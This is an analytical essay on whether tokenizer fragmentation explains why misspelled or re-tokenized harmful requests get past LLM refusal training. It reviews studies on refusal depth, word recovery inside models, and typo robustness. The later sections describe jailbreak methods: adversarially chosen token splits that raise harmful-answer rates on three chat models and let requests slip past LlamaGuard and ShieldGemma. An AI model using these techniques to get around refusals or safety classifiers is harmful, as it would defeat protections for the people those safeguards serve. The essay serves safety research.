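# Does Tokenization Explain Why Misspelled Requests Get Past Refusal Training?

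## Tokenization, refusal training and the explanation under test

Before a large language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model works on this sequence of tokens rather than reading letter by letter. Developers of chat models train them to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training. It works fairly well on plainly worded requests, but models sometimes comply when the same request contains typos, swapped letters or odd capitals.

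One explanation for why misspelled requests get past refusal training is that a changed letter makes the tokenizer split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which refusal training never covered. Machine translation systems had a similar weakness years earlier, and researchers developed remedies for it. Whether those remedies also help with refusals depends partly on whether the tokenizer is the cause.

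### How a tokenizer splits words

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a workaround for any other word. With BPE, the list instead holds pieces of words, which a system can combine to spell any word.

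The algorithm starts from single characters plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts every adjacent pair of units in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Each joining is a merge, and the number of merges is the only setting the developer has to choose. In a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues list four merges, in this order (the dot marks the end of a word):

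1. r + · becomes r·
2. l + o becomes lo
3. lo + w becomes low
4. e + r· becomes er·

To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order they were learned. For example, "lower" does not occur in the toy training text, but the merges turn it into low + er·.

The same four merges show how a typo changes a word's tokens. Swapping two letters in "lower" gives "lwoer", where l is no longer next to o, so the tokenizer can't build lo or low. It returns l + w + o + er·, four tokens instead of the two for the correct spelling. Splitting a word into more and smaller tokens than its usual form is called fragmentation. Doubling the first letter instead gives "llower", which becomes l + low + er· and keeps both original tokens. How much a word fragments therefore depends on which letter changes as well as on how many do.

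A tokenizer returns one split per text, but its vocabulary allows many. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, define a tokenization of a text as any sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the text when joined end to end. The canonical tokenization is the one BPE produces by applying its merges in order until none applies, and all others are non-canonical. In the toy vocabulary, "low" and "er·" can each be spelled three ways, so "lower" has nine tokenizations, eight of them non-canonical. In a real example from the same paper, the tokenizer of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, splits "penguin" as p + enguin, although peng + uin is equally valid. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

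Training data contain almost none of this variety. A LessWrong forum post, *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, points out that models see only canonical sequences in pretraining and in the first round of fine-tuning. *LiteToken* (2026) says this fixed splitting limits robustness to noisy input and motivated BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random so that training includes other splits.

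### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Refusals come mostly from later stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example prompts with the responses they want. For a prompt x and a response y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each response token, given the prompt and the response so far. For a harmful prompt the response in the data is a refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses per prompt, one of them marked as better. It raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, taking the model from before this stage as the reference point.

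A safety pair for DPO consists of a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. Such pairs can be hard to get. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety data, drew its pairs from the fine-tuned model's own responses, but most harmful prompts produced no pair because the model never complied with them.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, can be examined more closely because its developers published the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list 2,152,112 SFT prompts for the Instruct version, of which 110,295 (about 5%) come from three safety datasets. In DPO, the safety share is 26,671 of 259,922 (about 10%). These counts leave out an earlier round of SFT on reasoning data, which produced the model that Instruct training started from.

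Most of the drop in unsafe answers seems to have come from SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the model after SFT to 3.0%, and the final Instruct model to 3.9%. DPO made the rate worse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) suggests that this happened because Olmo 3's post-training data include samples that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and it reports that robustness on jailbreak benchmarks fell during DPO. The developers' own safety score hardly changed at that stage (89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO), so the harm from DPO may depend on the benchmark. For this model at least, claims about what refusal training covered are mainly about the SFT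 data.

Much of what refusal training changes is at the very start of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base version, which had no refusal training, begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B. Pretraining already teaches a model that a text that opens as a refusal normally continues as one, so refusal training can work by changing little beyond the first few tokens.

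Qi and colleagues found signs that refusal training mainly changes how a response begins. When they compared trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, the two differed most over the first few tokens. They attribute this to how the models are trained. Nobody writes SFT examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalize.

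The depth of refusal training's effect on a response depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version and reports that the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the response. When training mainly affects the first few tokens, a small drop in the probability of "I cannot" can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

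That probability depends on what the model has computed by the end of the prompt. At every token, a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for prompts that call for a refusal, and used the difference as a refusal direction. They mostly took the activations from just before the response begins. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse more. They found eleven such directions for different kinds of non-compliance. Many were quite dissimilar, yet shifting the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) places the model's assessment of harm at a similar point, in the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. So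 a weakened signal for refusal means that the activations lie less far along such a direction when the response starts, and the model is less likely to open with a refusal.

It is less clear which features of a prompt contribute to the signal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, present evidence that it depends heavily on surface wording. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one on safety examples that opened with a stock refusal and the other on examples that gave only the reasons against the request. Both versions complied with about 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The stock-refusal version answered 39% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, compared with 71% for the reasons-only version. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon.

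If a refusal can depend on the words "blow up", misspelling them might remove the cue to refuse. But Kim and Kim did not test misspellings, and the cue could just as well be a sequence of letters as a particular token.

### The tokenization explanation and the coverage explanation

The tokenization explanation is a chain with five links:

1. A letter in the request changes.
2. The word that marks the request as harmful fragments.
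3. The model still understands the request.
4. The signal for refusal weakens, because training tied it to the word's usual tokens.
5. The response opens with something other than a refusal, and the model complies.

Li, Liu and Wu (2026) describe roughly this mechanism in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* and test it on five model families. Geh and colleagues similarly argue that safety training lowers the probability of harmful answers around the canonical tokenization, so the same text tokenized in a non-canonical way may partly escape the effect.

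The explanation depends on every link in the chain. Without the third, a misspelled request would confuse the model and get no usable answer. The evidence for this link is decent, though it varies by model. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), splitting the questions of the knowledge test MMLU into tokens at random lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 3.7 points from 71.7, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's by 16.3 points from 59.5. The fourth link is the contested one, because a signal can weaken for reasons unrelated to tokens.

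The broader alternative goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which observed that pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. This leaves the model with abilities that safety training does not cover. On an unusual input, the model can still follow instructions but fails to refuse, which the paper calls mismatched generalization. Its examples include text encodings, other languages and odd output formats as well as altered spelling. Olmo 3 gives an idea of the gap in training data, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and roughly 137,000 safety prompts in its Instruct stages. Wei and colleagues had no such figures for the models they tested, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so they could only infer what the safety data lacked.

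The tokenization explanation is in one sense a special case of the coverage explanation. Both attribute the failure to a gap in refusal training, but in the tokenization explanation the gap consists of missing token sequences. Under the coverage explanation, the tokenizer need not matter, because misspelled requests would be rare in safety data however a model processed text. A model that processed raw letters could have the same gap.

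The two explanations suggest different fixes. If misspelled requests get past refusal training because of how they are split into tokens, varying the splits in training should help, as should using a byte-level model, which reads the bytes of a text without a fixed vocabulary of subwords. If they get past because the safety data covers too narrow a range of requests, developers need to add misspelled requests to that data, even if they change the tokenizer.

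### Three claims and a confound

"Tokenization explains it" can mean at least three things:

- Sufficiency: a changed token split is enough to weaken refusal, even with every letter in place.
- Necessity: misspelling weakens refusal only through the changed split. If the split did no damage, the model would refuse the misspelled request as it refuses the clean one.
- Share: the changed split accounts for most of the effect of misspelling, though perhaps not all of it.

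The sufficiency claim is the weakest of these for practical purposes, because a changed split might weaken refusal a little while typos weaken it mostly in some other way. The necessity claim is very strong, and a single well-controlled counterexample would refute it. The share claim matters most for the remedies, because the share limits how much a better way of splitting words could achieve.

Ordinary misspelling experiments cannot distinguish between these claims, because a typo changes the letters and the tokens together. A misspelled word is a different string with its own canonical tokenization. For example, the canonical tokenization of "lower" is low + er·, and that of "lwoer" is l + w + o + er·. If a model refuses less after a typo, the cause could be the unfamiliar tokens, the unfamiliar spelling, or the impression that a careless or hurried person wrote the message.

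One way around this is to keep the text unchanged and feed the model a non-canonical tokenization of it, so that only the tokens vary. Jain, Day and Can (2026) recommend this method in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* because typos and paraphrases also change the text itself. Their example is "probable", a single token that can also be split into "prob" + "able".

With some care a re-split can match a typo closely. The toy vocabulary allows "lower" as l + o + w + er·, which has the same number of tokens as the misspelled l + w + o + er·, and even the same tokens in another order. If C is the rate of harmful answers on clean text, S the rate on re-split text and M the rate on misspelled text, a rough estimate of the share is

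(S − C) / (M − C).

With hypothetical rates of 2%, 7% and 22%, the split would account for a quarter of the effect. This estimate assumes that the re-split breaks up words about as much as the typos do, and that the effects of letters and tokens are additive.

Even a matched re-split is much rarer in pretraining data than a typo. Web text contains many typos, so pretraining includes many misspelled words in their canonical tokenization, but it includes almost no non-canonical splits of correctly spelled words. Re-splitting may therefore disturb a model in ways that typos do not, and a large effect from re-splitting would not necessarily carry over to typos.

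The other approach is to replace the tokenizer, which changes how the model reads the same letters. A byte-level model has no subwords to fragment, and a typo changes only the bytes where it occurs. If such a model still refuses misspelled requests less often than clean ones, fragmentation cannot be the cause. But a different tokenizer nearly always comes with a different model, with different training data and refusal training. It is therefore safer to compare how much each model's refusal rate changes from clean to misspelled requests than to compare the two models' refusal rates directly.

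| | Re-split the unchanged text | Give the misspelled text to a model that does not fragment it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Refusal weakens | No prediction |
| Necessity | No firm prediction, since a changed split might do harm only together with changed letters | Refusal holds as it does for clean text |
| Share | Refusal weakens by most of the amount that matched misspellings cause, if the effects add | Most of the loss disappears |
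| Coverage explanation, with no special role for the tokenizer | Refusal may weaken, since safety training lacked such splits too | The loss remains unless safety training included misspellings |

The first column is weaker evidence against the coverage explanation than it may seem. Safety training also left out non-canonical splits, so a loss of refusal on them is consistent with both explanations. The second column separates the two better, but few models allow a clean test.

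Both tests also depend on how an experiment scores the answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful, often by another language model. A model that misreads a request and gives an irrelevant answer counts as safe on this measure, although it has not refused. Wei and colleagues kept a separate "unclear" category for such cases. Without one, a low attack success rate under heavy re-splitting could mean either that the model still refused harmful requests or that it no longer understood them.

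## How language models read misspelled and unusually split words

The tokenization explanation holds only if a model still understands a misspelled request after its key word is split into several tokens. Researchers have tested whether models can do this on harmless benchmark questions, by splitting correctly spelled text in unusual places and by adding typos.

### Correct spelling, unusual splits

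*Broken Tokens?* ran the broadest test in English, using 20 benchmarks that cover science exams, common sense, trivia, reading comprehension and mathematics. It tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw the questions in three forms: with their canonical tokens, with a split chosen at random from all splits finer than the canonical one, and with every character as a separate token. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

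| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures are high for input that was absent from the models' training. They somewhat overstate the weakest model's ability, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, random splitting lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 77.0% to 39.6%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell only 1.8 points from 86.4%. How well a model understands a re-split question therefore depends heavily on the model.

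In tests that varied how finely text was split, performance generally fell as the number of tokens increased. An ordinary typo is a mild case because it fragments one word and leaves the rest of the sentence in its usual tokens.

Unfamiliar token sequences are not harmful in themselves, at least for some tasks, and can even help. Llama-3.1-8B's usual tokens group digits in threes from the left, and with them it added ten-digit numbers correctly 36.5% of the time. Grouping the digits from the right, as commas do, raised this to 70.2%. Splitting words into characters also made the model better at counting letters.

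However, models may handle unusual splits better in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran six benchmarks in 27 languages. Random splitting lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 24% on average, Qwen3-8B's by 11% and Gemma-3-12B's by 10%. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

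Ghosh and Jyothi also checked whether the models did worse only because the inputs were longer. They repeated one benchmark using only re-splits whose token count was within 5% of the canonical split's, and most of the loss remained. This suggests that moving token boundaries does some harm even when the number of tokens hardly changes.

### Reading comes from pretraining, clean answers from SFT

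Base models, which have had only pretraining, did much worse on this kind of input. *Broken Tokens?* followed two model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, through their training stages. The researchers gave each checkpoint open-ended instructions split into characters and measured what share of the words in its replies were among the 10,000 most common in English. The share was at most 32% for the base models, one of which answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Much of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

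To find out what SFT contributed, the researchers fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The spelling score was 79% with ordinary SFT, 7% without the formatting that separates the instruction from the response, and 18% when the formatting was kept but the instruction was replaced with the opening of the response. SFT seems to matter because it teaches the model to treat the prompt and its own reply as separate turns, so the model no longer continues the prompt in the same style.

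Base models may give garbled replies because they take unusual splits for misspellings and imitate them. Two small tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. In the first, the model was asked to repeat a word that had been split into characters, correcting any typos. The base version succeeded on 90.8% of the words and the instruction-tuned version on 92.0%, so both could read most of them. In the second, the model saw a misspelled word in its usual tokens next to the correct word split into characters, and was asked to pick the misspelled one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%.

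Jain and colleagues also found that models learn to read re-split text during pretraining. They showed OLMo-2-7B a passage in a non-canonical tokenization, followed by the same passage in its canonical one. They measured how well the model predicted the second copy using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token. Surprisal averaged roughly 2.5 per token without the first copy and about 0.06 with it, so the model had recognized nearly all of the re-split text. This benefit grew across pretraining checkpoints.

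These results complicate the argument that refusal fails on unusual splits because safety data never contained them. Ordinary SFT data doesn't contain them either, yet models still answer such prompts in clean prose, so a gap in the data isn't enough to predict a failure. Refusal may still be harder to carry over, because a model has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it, but can write fluently whatever the prompt contains.

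The second test also bears on whether re-splitting words is a good stand-in for typos. If a model can't distinguish a re-split word from a misspelled one, it may process them more similarly than their token sequences suggest. But the test only shows that the model can't report the difference when prompted, and its activations for the two could still differ.

### How a model puts a split word back together

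Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked inside three instruction-tuned models to see how they read text that arrives one character at a time. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations at every token. Yang and colleagues argue that the models rebuild the usual tokens internally and then work with those:

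1. Each character enters the model as a separate token.
2. In the early layers, the characters of a word exchange information through attention, the operation by which the activations at one token take in information from others.
3. The activations at those characters come to resemble the representation of the word's usual token.
4. Later layers use this rebuilt representation to work out the answer.

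To measure recovery, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vocabulary. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. For the activations h at one character in a given layer, they computed

p = softmax(W h),

where W contains the embeddings of all tokens and p gives each token a score according to how well it matches h. They kept the five best matches at each character. If T is the set of canonical tokens in the text and P the set of all tokens among these matches, the recovery score of the layer is

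R = |T ∩ P| / |T|,

the share of canonical tokens that turn up. For "penguin", the question is whether the Llama 3 tokens p and enguin appear among the best matches after the model has read seven separate letters. A stricter version counted a token only if it turned up at its own characters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers was the same.

In their best layers, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71% depending on the benchmark, and Qwen2.5-7B only 51% to 55%. Yet Qwen's accuracy held up about as well as Gemma's, while Llama's fell by more than 30 points on every benchmark. A model's best score in any layer is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses compared with other models.

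The timing of recovery may explain part of this. Gemma recovered most tokens in the early layers, while Llama recovered roughly a quarter there and most of the rest only in the middle and late layers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with stronger early recovery also lost less accuracy. The link is weaker between families. Mistral-7B had a recovery pattern much like that of Qwen2.5-7B, but it lost 58 points on easy science questions, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.

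A model might rebuild words without making any use of them, so Yang and colleagues tried removing the rebuilt word. For each canonical token they took a direction w, the list of numbers that the model uses to score that token as a possible output. At the characters of that token, they replaced the activations h with

h − ⟨h, w⟩ w,

where ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h points along w. This subtracts what h has in common with the recovered token and leaves the rest. They did this from a chosen layer through to the last. Starting in the early layers, where words first become recoverable, accuracy dropped substantially. Starting late, it hardly changed, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. In Llama, removing the small group of tokens that it recovers early did most of the damage.

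A second intervention blocked the characters of each token from attending to one another. Doing this in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models, and accuracy fell most when the blocking began early. When asked for the capital of France with the question split into single characters, one model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Blocking attention only among the letters of "France" lowered this to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model's top answers were still capital cities, but it no longer reliably identified the country.

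If this account is right, it counts against the tokenization explanation, because a model that rebuilds a word's usual representation in its early layers should also recover whatever refusal training attached to that representation. Fragmentation could then weaken refusal only where the rebuilding is incomplete or happens too late. Rebuilding is often incomplete for longer tokens. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters, although the gap was smaller in the other two models.

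### What a typo changes besides the split

In the word recovery experiments, the characters still spell the original word, but after a typo the model has to infer which word the writer meant. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tried to separate the effect of this inference from the effect of the unusual split.

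Their models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". Each definition came in three versions: clean, with a typo, and correctly spelled but re-split into as many tokens as the typo produced. For instance, the typo "youneg" becomes you + neg, and the matching re-split of "young" is y + oung. The researchers then looked for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that were more active on the typo version than on both of the others. For a neuron n the score is

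Δₙ = typo activation − max(clean activation, re-split activation).

They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons and switched them off. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, this lowered accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%. When they switched off the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was 87%.

This suggests that the models respond to something in a typo besides the changed split, but the evidence is fairly weak. Selecting the top 0.5% always yields some neurons, whatever their function. These neurons were also just as important for clean text, where switching them off lowered accuracy from 100% to 84%. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons help with grammar and word structure in general, and note that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

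Jain and colleagues compared the two kinds of change over the course of training. They gave pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B a set of programming tasks and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. The displacement caused by a changed prompt in layer ℓ is

x = h(changed) − h(original),

where h is the list of activations in that layer. The researchers averaged x over many re-splits of the same prompt and measured the length of the result, then did the same for typos. The two followed the same course. As training went on, the average displacement shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew.

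The growth in the last layer is hard to interpret because it may come from rescaling rather than further processing of the prompt. The paper's "final layer" differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, which rescales the activations before the model turns them into predictions. The predictions still depend on these rescaled activations, so differences that training has reduced elsewhere can affect the first word of a response.

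The size of a shift in a model's activations also does not show how the shift affects refusal. Joad and colleagues found that refusal depends on how far the activations lie along certain directions, so a small shift along one of these could matter more than a large shift in an unrelated direction. Jain and colleagues measured how far the activations moved on programming tasks, in checkpoints that had not yet had refusal training.

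Jain and colleagues also compared how typos and re-splits affect the instruction-tuned model's performance on 164 programming tasks. They ran each task many times with different typos or re-splits and recorded how often at least one of k attempts produced a working program. Typos gave better results than re-splits for every k. Jain and colleagues suggest that visible changes to the text push the model toward a wider range of solutions. A simpler explanation is that typos did less damage, since fewer tasks failed almost every time with typos. The two changes weren't closely matched, however, because typos lengthened the prompts less and the researchers added them only to the written description of each task.

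If re-splitting is the more disruptive change for a model like this one, the earlier estimate of the tokenizer's share, (S − C) / (M − C), could be too high.

### Realistic typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, measured how typos affect performance on a wider range of tasks. They built a generator that imitates slips on each language's keyboard layout, and tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on benchmarks in 12 languages. Human judges rated the generator's English typos as natural in 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with about 5 of 15 for typos that ignored the keyboard layout.

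Typos lowered scores least on classification. In one of these tasks, XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models scored almost the same as on clean text. Even with seven for every ten words, the OLMo models lost less than 10 points. Scores on multi-step arithmetic fell much more. On MGSM, a set of school word problems, the Qwen models fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest typo rate, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from around 48% to 33% with four typos for every ten words. The typo generator did not change numbers, so the drop was not just a result of wrong figures in the problems.

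Some of this contrast comes from how the tasks are scored. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would still get about a third right. In a smaller comparison with one Gemma model and four languages, XNLI accuracy fell from 55.8% at the lowest typo rate to 43.2% at the highest, losing more than half of its margin over guessing. Classification is robust to light noise, but heavy noise hurts it more than the raw scores suggest.

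The kind of typo mattered too. On MGSM in the same comparison, the model scored 42.7% with keyboard-like typos at the middle rate and 26.0% with typos unrelated to keyboard layout. It scored 36.2% with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, although that collection also includes some swapped words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle human-like typos better because pretraining data contains similar ones. This would fit the coverage explanation, but the evidence is only suggestive because different typos also produce different tokens.

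Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions, but that typos lowered their scores about as much, and sometimes more. This seems to contradict *Broken Tokens?*, but the two studies gave base models different tasks. *Broken Tokens?* had them write open-ended replies, where imitating the prompt ruins the answer. Zhao and colleagues mostly set tasks with a definite answer and first showed the models three worked examples, which made the expected form of the answer clear. Together, the results suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to reply cleanly to messy text but doesn't make it much better at reading that text.

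### From understanding to refusal

A capable model will usually interpret a request with one or two typos correctly. Models, particularly small ones, interpret heavily altered text less reliably, and the arithmetic results suggest that the quality of an answer may decline before the model misidentifies the topic. A model could therefore comply with a heavily misspelled request and still get the steps wrong. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on whether the judge scores compliance or accuracy.

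A model can understand misspelled text well and still fail to refuse a harmful request, because a refusal can depend on fewer words than a benchmark answer does. A typical exam question contains many clues to its answer, so a model can misread one word and still choose correctly. A refusal may depend on a single word, as Kim and Kim's balloon example suggests. If the model fails to recover that word, it may not notice that the request is harmful, even though its benchmark average will hardly change. It may also miss what the request is about, as in the France example, and give an answer of little use to the person asking. A misspelling can therefore get a useful harmful answer only if the model recovers enough of the word to follow the request but not enough to trigger a refusal.

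A model could understand a misspelled request but fail to refuse it if refusing requires recovering more of the misspelled word than understanding does. A partly recovered word might be enough for a sensible reply without changing the activations enough to make "I cannot" the most likely opening. It might just as well be enough for both. These ability tests can't settle this because their questions contained nothing to refuse. Geh and colleagues tested harmful requests and found that some ways of splitting the same text into tokens get past refusal.

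## Refusal when the text stays the same and only its tokens change

If unfamiliar tokens are enough to weaken refusal, a model should comply more often when someone splits a harmful request into different tokens without changing a letter. Geh and colleagues tested this on three chat models: Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). This is the cleanest test of the claim because the text stays identical.

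### Measuring how unusual a split is

A long request has too many tokenizations to test them all, so Geh and colleagues sorted them by their distance from the canonical one. They used a form of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, but they counted only the tokens added and not those removed. In their slides, they describe the distance more simply as the number of tokens in a split that the canonical split does not contain.

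Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck's poster on the same work, *Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]*, lists several ways to split "sloth" with the Llama 3 vocabulary. The canonical one is s + loth.

| Split | Tokens not in the canonical split | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| s + loth | none | 0 |
| slot + h | slot, h | 2 |
| s + l + oth | l, oth | 2 |
| sl + ot + h | sl, ot, h | 3 |
| s + l + o + t + h | l, o, t, h | 4 |

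Distances add up over a whole request, so longer texts can reach higher values. The measure also counts ten new tokens spread over words like "the" and "of" the same as ten in the word that makes a request harmful.

Most tokenizations of a text are a moderate distance from the canonical one. A random sample would have included few close to it, so the researchers sampled separately at each distance.

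### Understanding declines gradually

Geh and colleagues first checked whether the models still understood re-split text. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions of similar length, five at each of three levels of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of France, and a medium one for the capital of the country Georgia. They sampled 128 splits of each question at every distance and left the four answers in their usual tokens. The model's choice was the answer with the highest probability,

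choice = argmaxᵢ π(aᵢ | v),

where v is the re-split question and aᵢ is one of the four answers.

Accuracy fell smoothly as the splits got further from the canonical one, and splits close to it reduced accuracy only a little. The test had only fifteen questions, but *Broken Tokens?* found a similar decline on much larger benchmarks, so the result is probably sound.

### Refusal weakens too, at least for one request

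Geh and colleagues tested refusal with a single request for malicious software to attack a financial institution. They sampled 16 splits at each distance and generated 32 responses to each split, so each point on their curves averages 512 responses.

They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, an automated method that rates how useful a response is for the harmful purpose, from 0 to 1. Refusals score low, and so do irrelevant replies. A confused model producing nonsense therefore can't explain a score that rises with distance. A falling score could mean either more refusals or less understanding.

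The canonical split tended to score lowest, but the curves differed between models:

- Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell again. Geh and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects fading understanding.
- OLMo 2's score seemed to keep rising. They suggest that this model retains the meaning of re-split text more reliably.
- Gemma 2's scores stayed lower. Geh and colleagues plot them on a scale that ends at about 0.4, compared with about 0.8 for the other two models.

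The explanation for OLMo 2 is questionable. OLMo-2-7B handled unusual splits worst of the three models in *Broken Tokens?*. When every character was a separate token, its ARC-Challenge score fell to 32.4%, not far above guessing. Perhaps it can still follow a simple request when it can no longer answer exam questions. It may also look robust in this comparison only because the other two models are much smaller.

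The curves come from a single request, so it is hard to know which of their features would recur with others. Another request might have a different key word, or the model might refuse it more firmly.

The curves also cover far more fragmentation than ordinary typos cause. The request is about 100 characters long and the distances run up to about 100, so at the far end nearly every letter is its own token. Tsuji and colleagues matched the typo "youneg" with the re-split y + oung, which has a distance of about 2. A handful of typos would give a distance of perhaps 10, while Geh and colleagues report that random splits elicit harmful answers once the distance is large enough.

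A random split at a small distance will usually break up unimportant words and leave the key word whole. The fragmentation caused by a typo in the key word could therefore do more damage than the average for that distance suggests.

### Random splits on more requests

An older study, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), provides some evidence from a wider range of requests. It tested random re-splitting as a defence against a different kind of attack, in which a program adds a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request. The researchers expected such strings to depend on their exact tokens. Re-splitting lowered the rate of harmful answers from 79% to 52% for Vicuna-7B and from 95% to 52% for Guanaco-7B, but did not lower it for Falcon-7B.

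The researchers also re-split the harmful requests without adding a string, which is closer to the test needed here. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Usual tokens | Random re-splits |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 73% |

Falcon already complied with most requests, so its refusal rate could not fall much. Vicuna refused most of them, which makes it the most informative of the three models. Its rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, but that is a rise of only 5 percentage points.

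*Baseline Defenses* concludes that fine-tuned models are not good at refusing when the usual tokenization is disrupted. These figures support the weaker claim that moderate random re-splitting sometimes increases compliance a little. The curves for the single request suggest that heavier re-splitting could have a larger effect.

### Splits chosen because they work

Geh and colleagues also chose splits for how well they elicited harmful answers. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, these splits raised the average StrongREJECT score from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2, and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2.

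This is good evidence that, in these models, some changes to the tokens are enough to weaken refusal even when every letter stays the same. The effect appears on more than one request, but its size varies a lot between models. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave its highest harmfulness rating to 23.7% of Llama 3's responses on AdvBench, up from 1.1% with the usual tokens. For Gemma 2, on another set of 100 requests, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

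However, the selected splits can't be used to estimate how much of the effect of typos comes from tokens. These splits were chosen because they work, while the typos are arbitrary, so comparing the two with the earlier formula, (S − C) / (M − C), will exaggerate the tokenizer's share. A fair estimate needs re-splits that are as arbitrary as the typos and break up the same words.

Geh and colleagues then gave the selected splits to two safety classifiers, which label prompts as harmful or safe. Meta's LlamaGuard shares a tokenizer with Llama 3, and Google's ShieldGemma shares one with Gemma 2, so each classifier could receive the same tokens as the matching chat model. LlamaGuard missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests with their usual tokens and 16.2% with the selected splits. ShieldGemma missed 53.3% and 63.3%, respectively.

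The researchers had chosen these splits for their effect on the chat models, not on the classifiers. In a separate check with 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, LlamaGuard's average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.91 to 0.84 for the harmful questions and rose from 0.02 to 0.03 for the harmless ones. Re-splitting therefore made LlamaGuard somewhat worse at recognizing harm without making it erratic in general.

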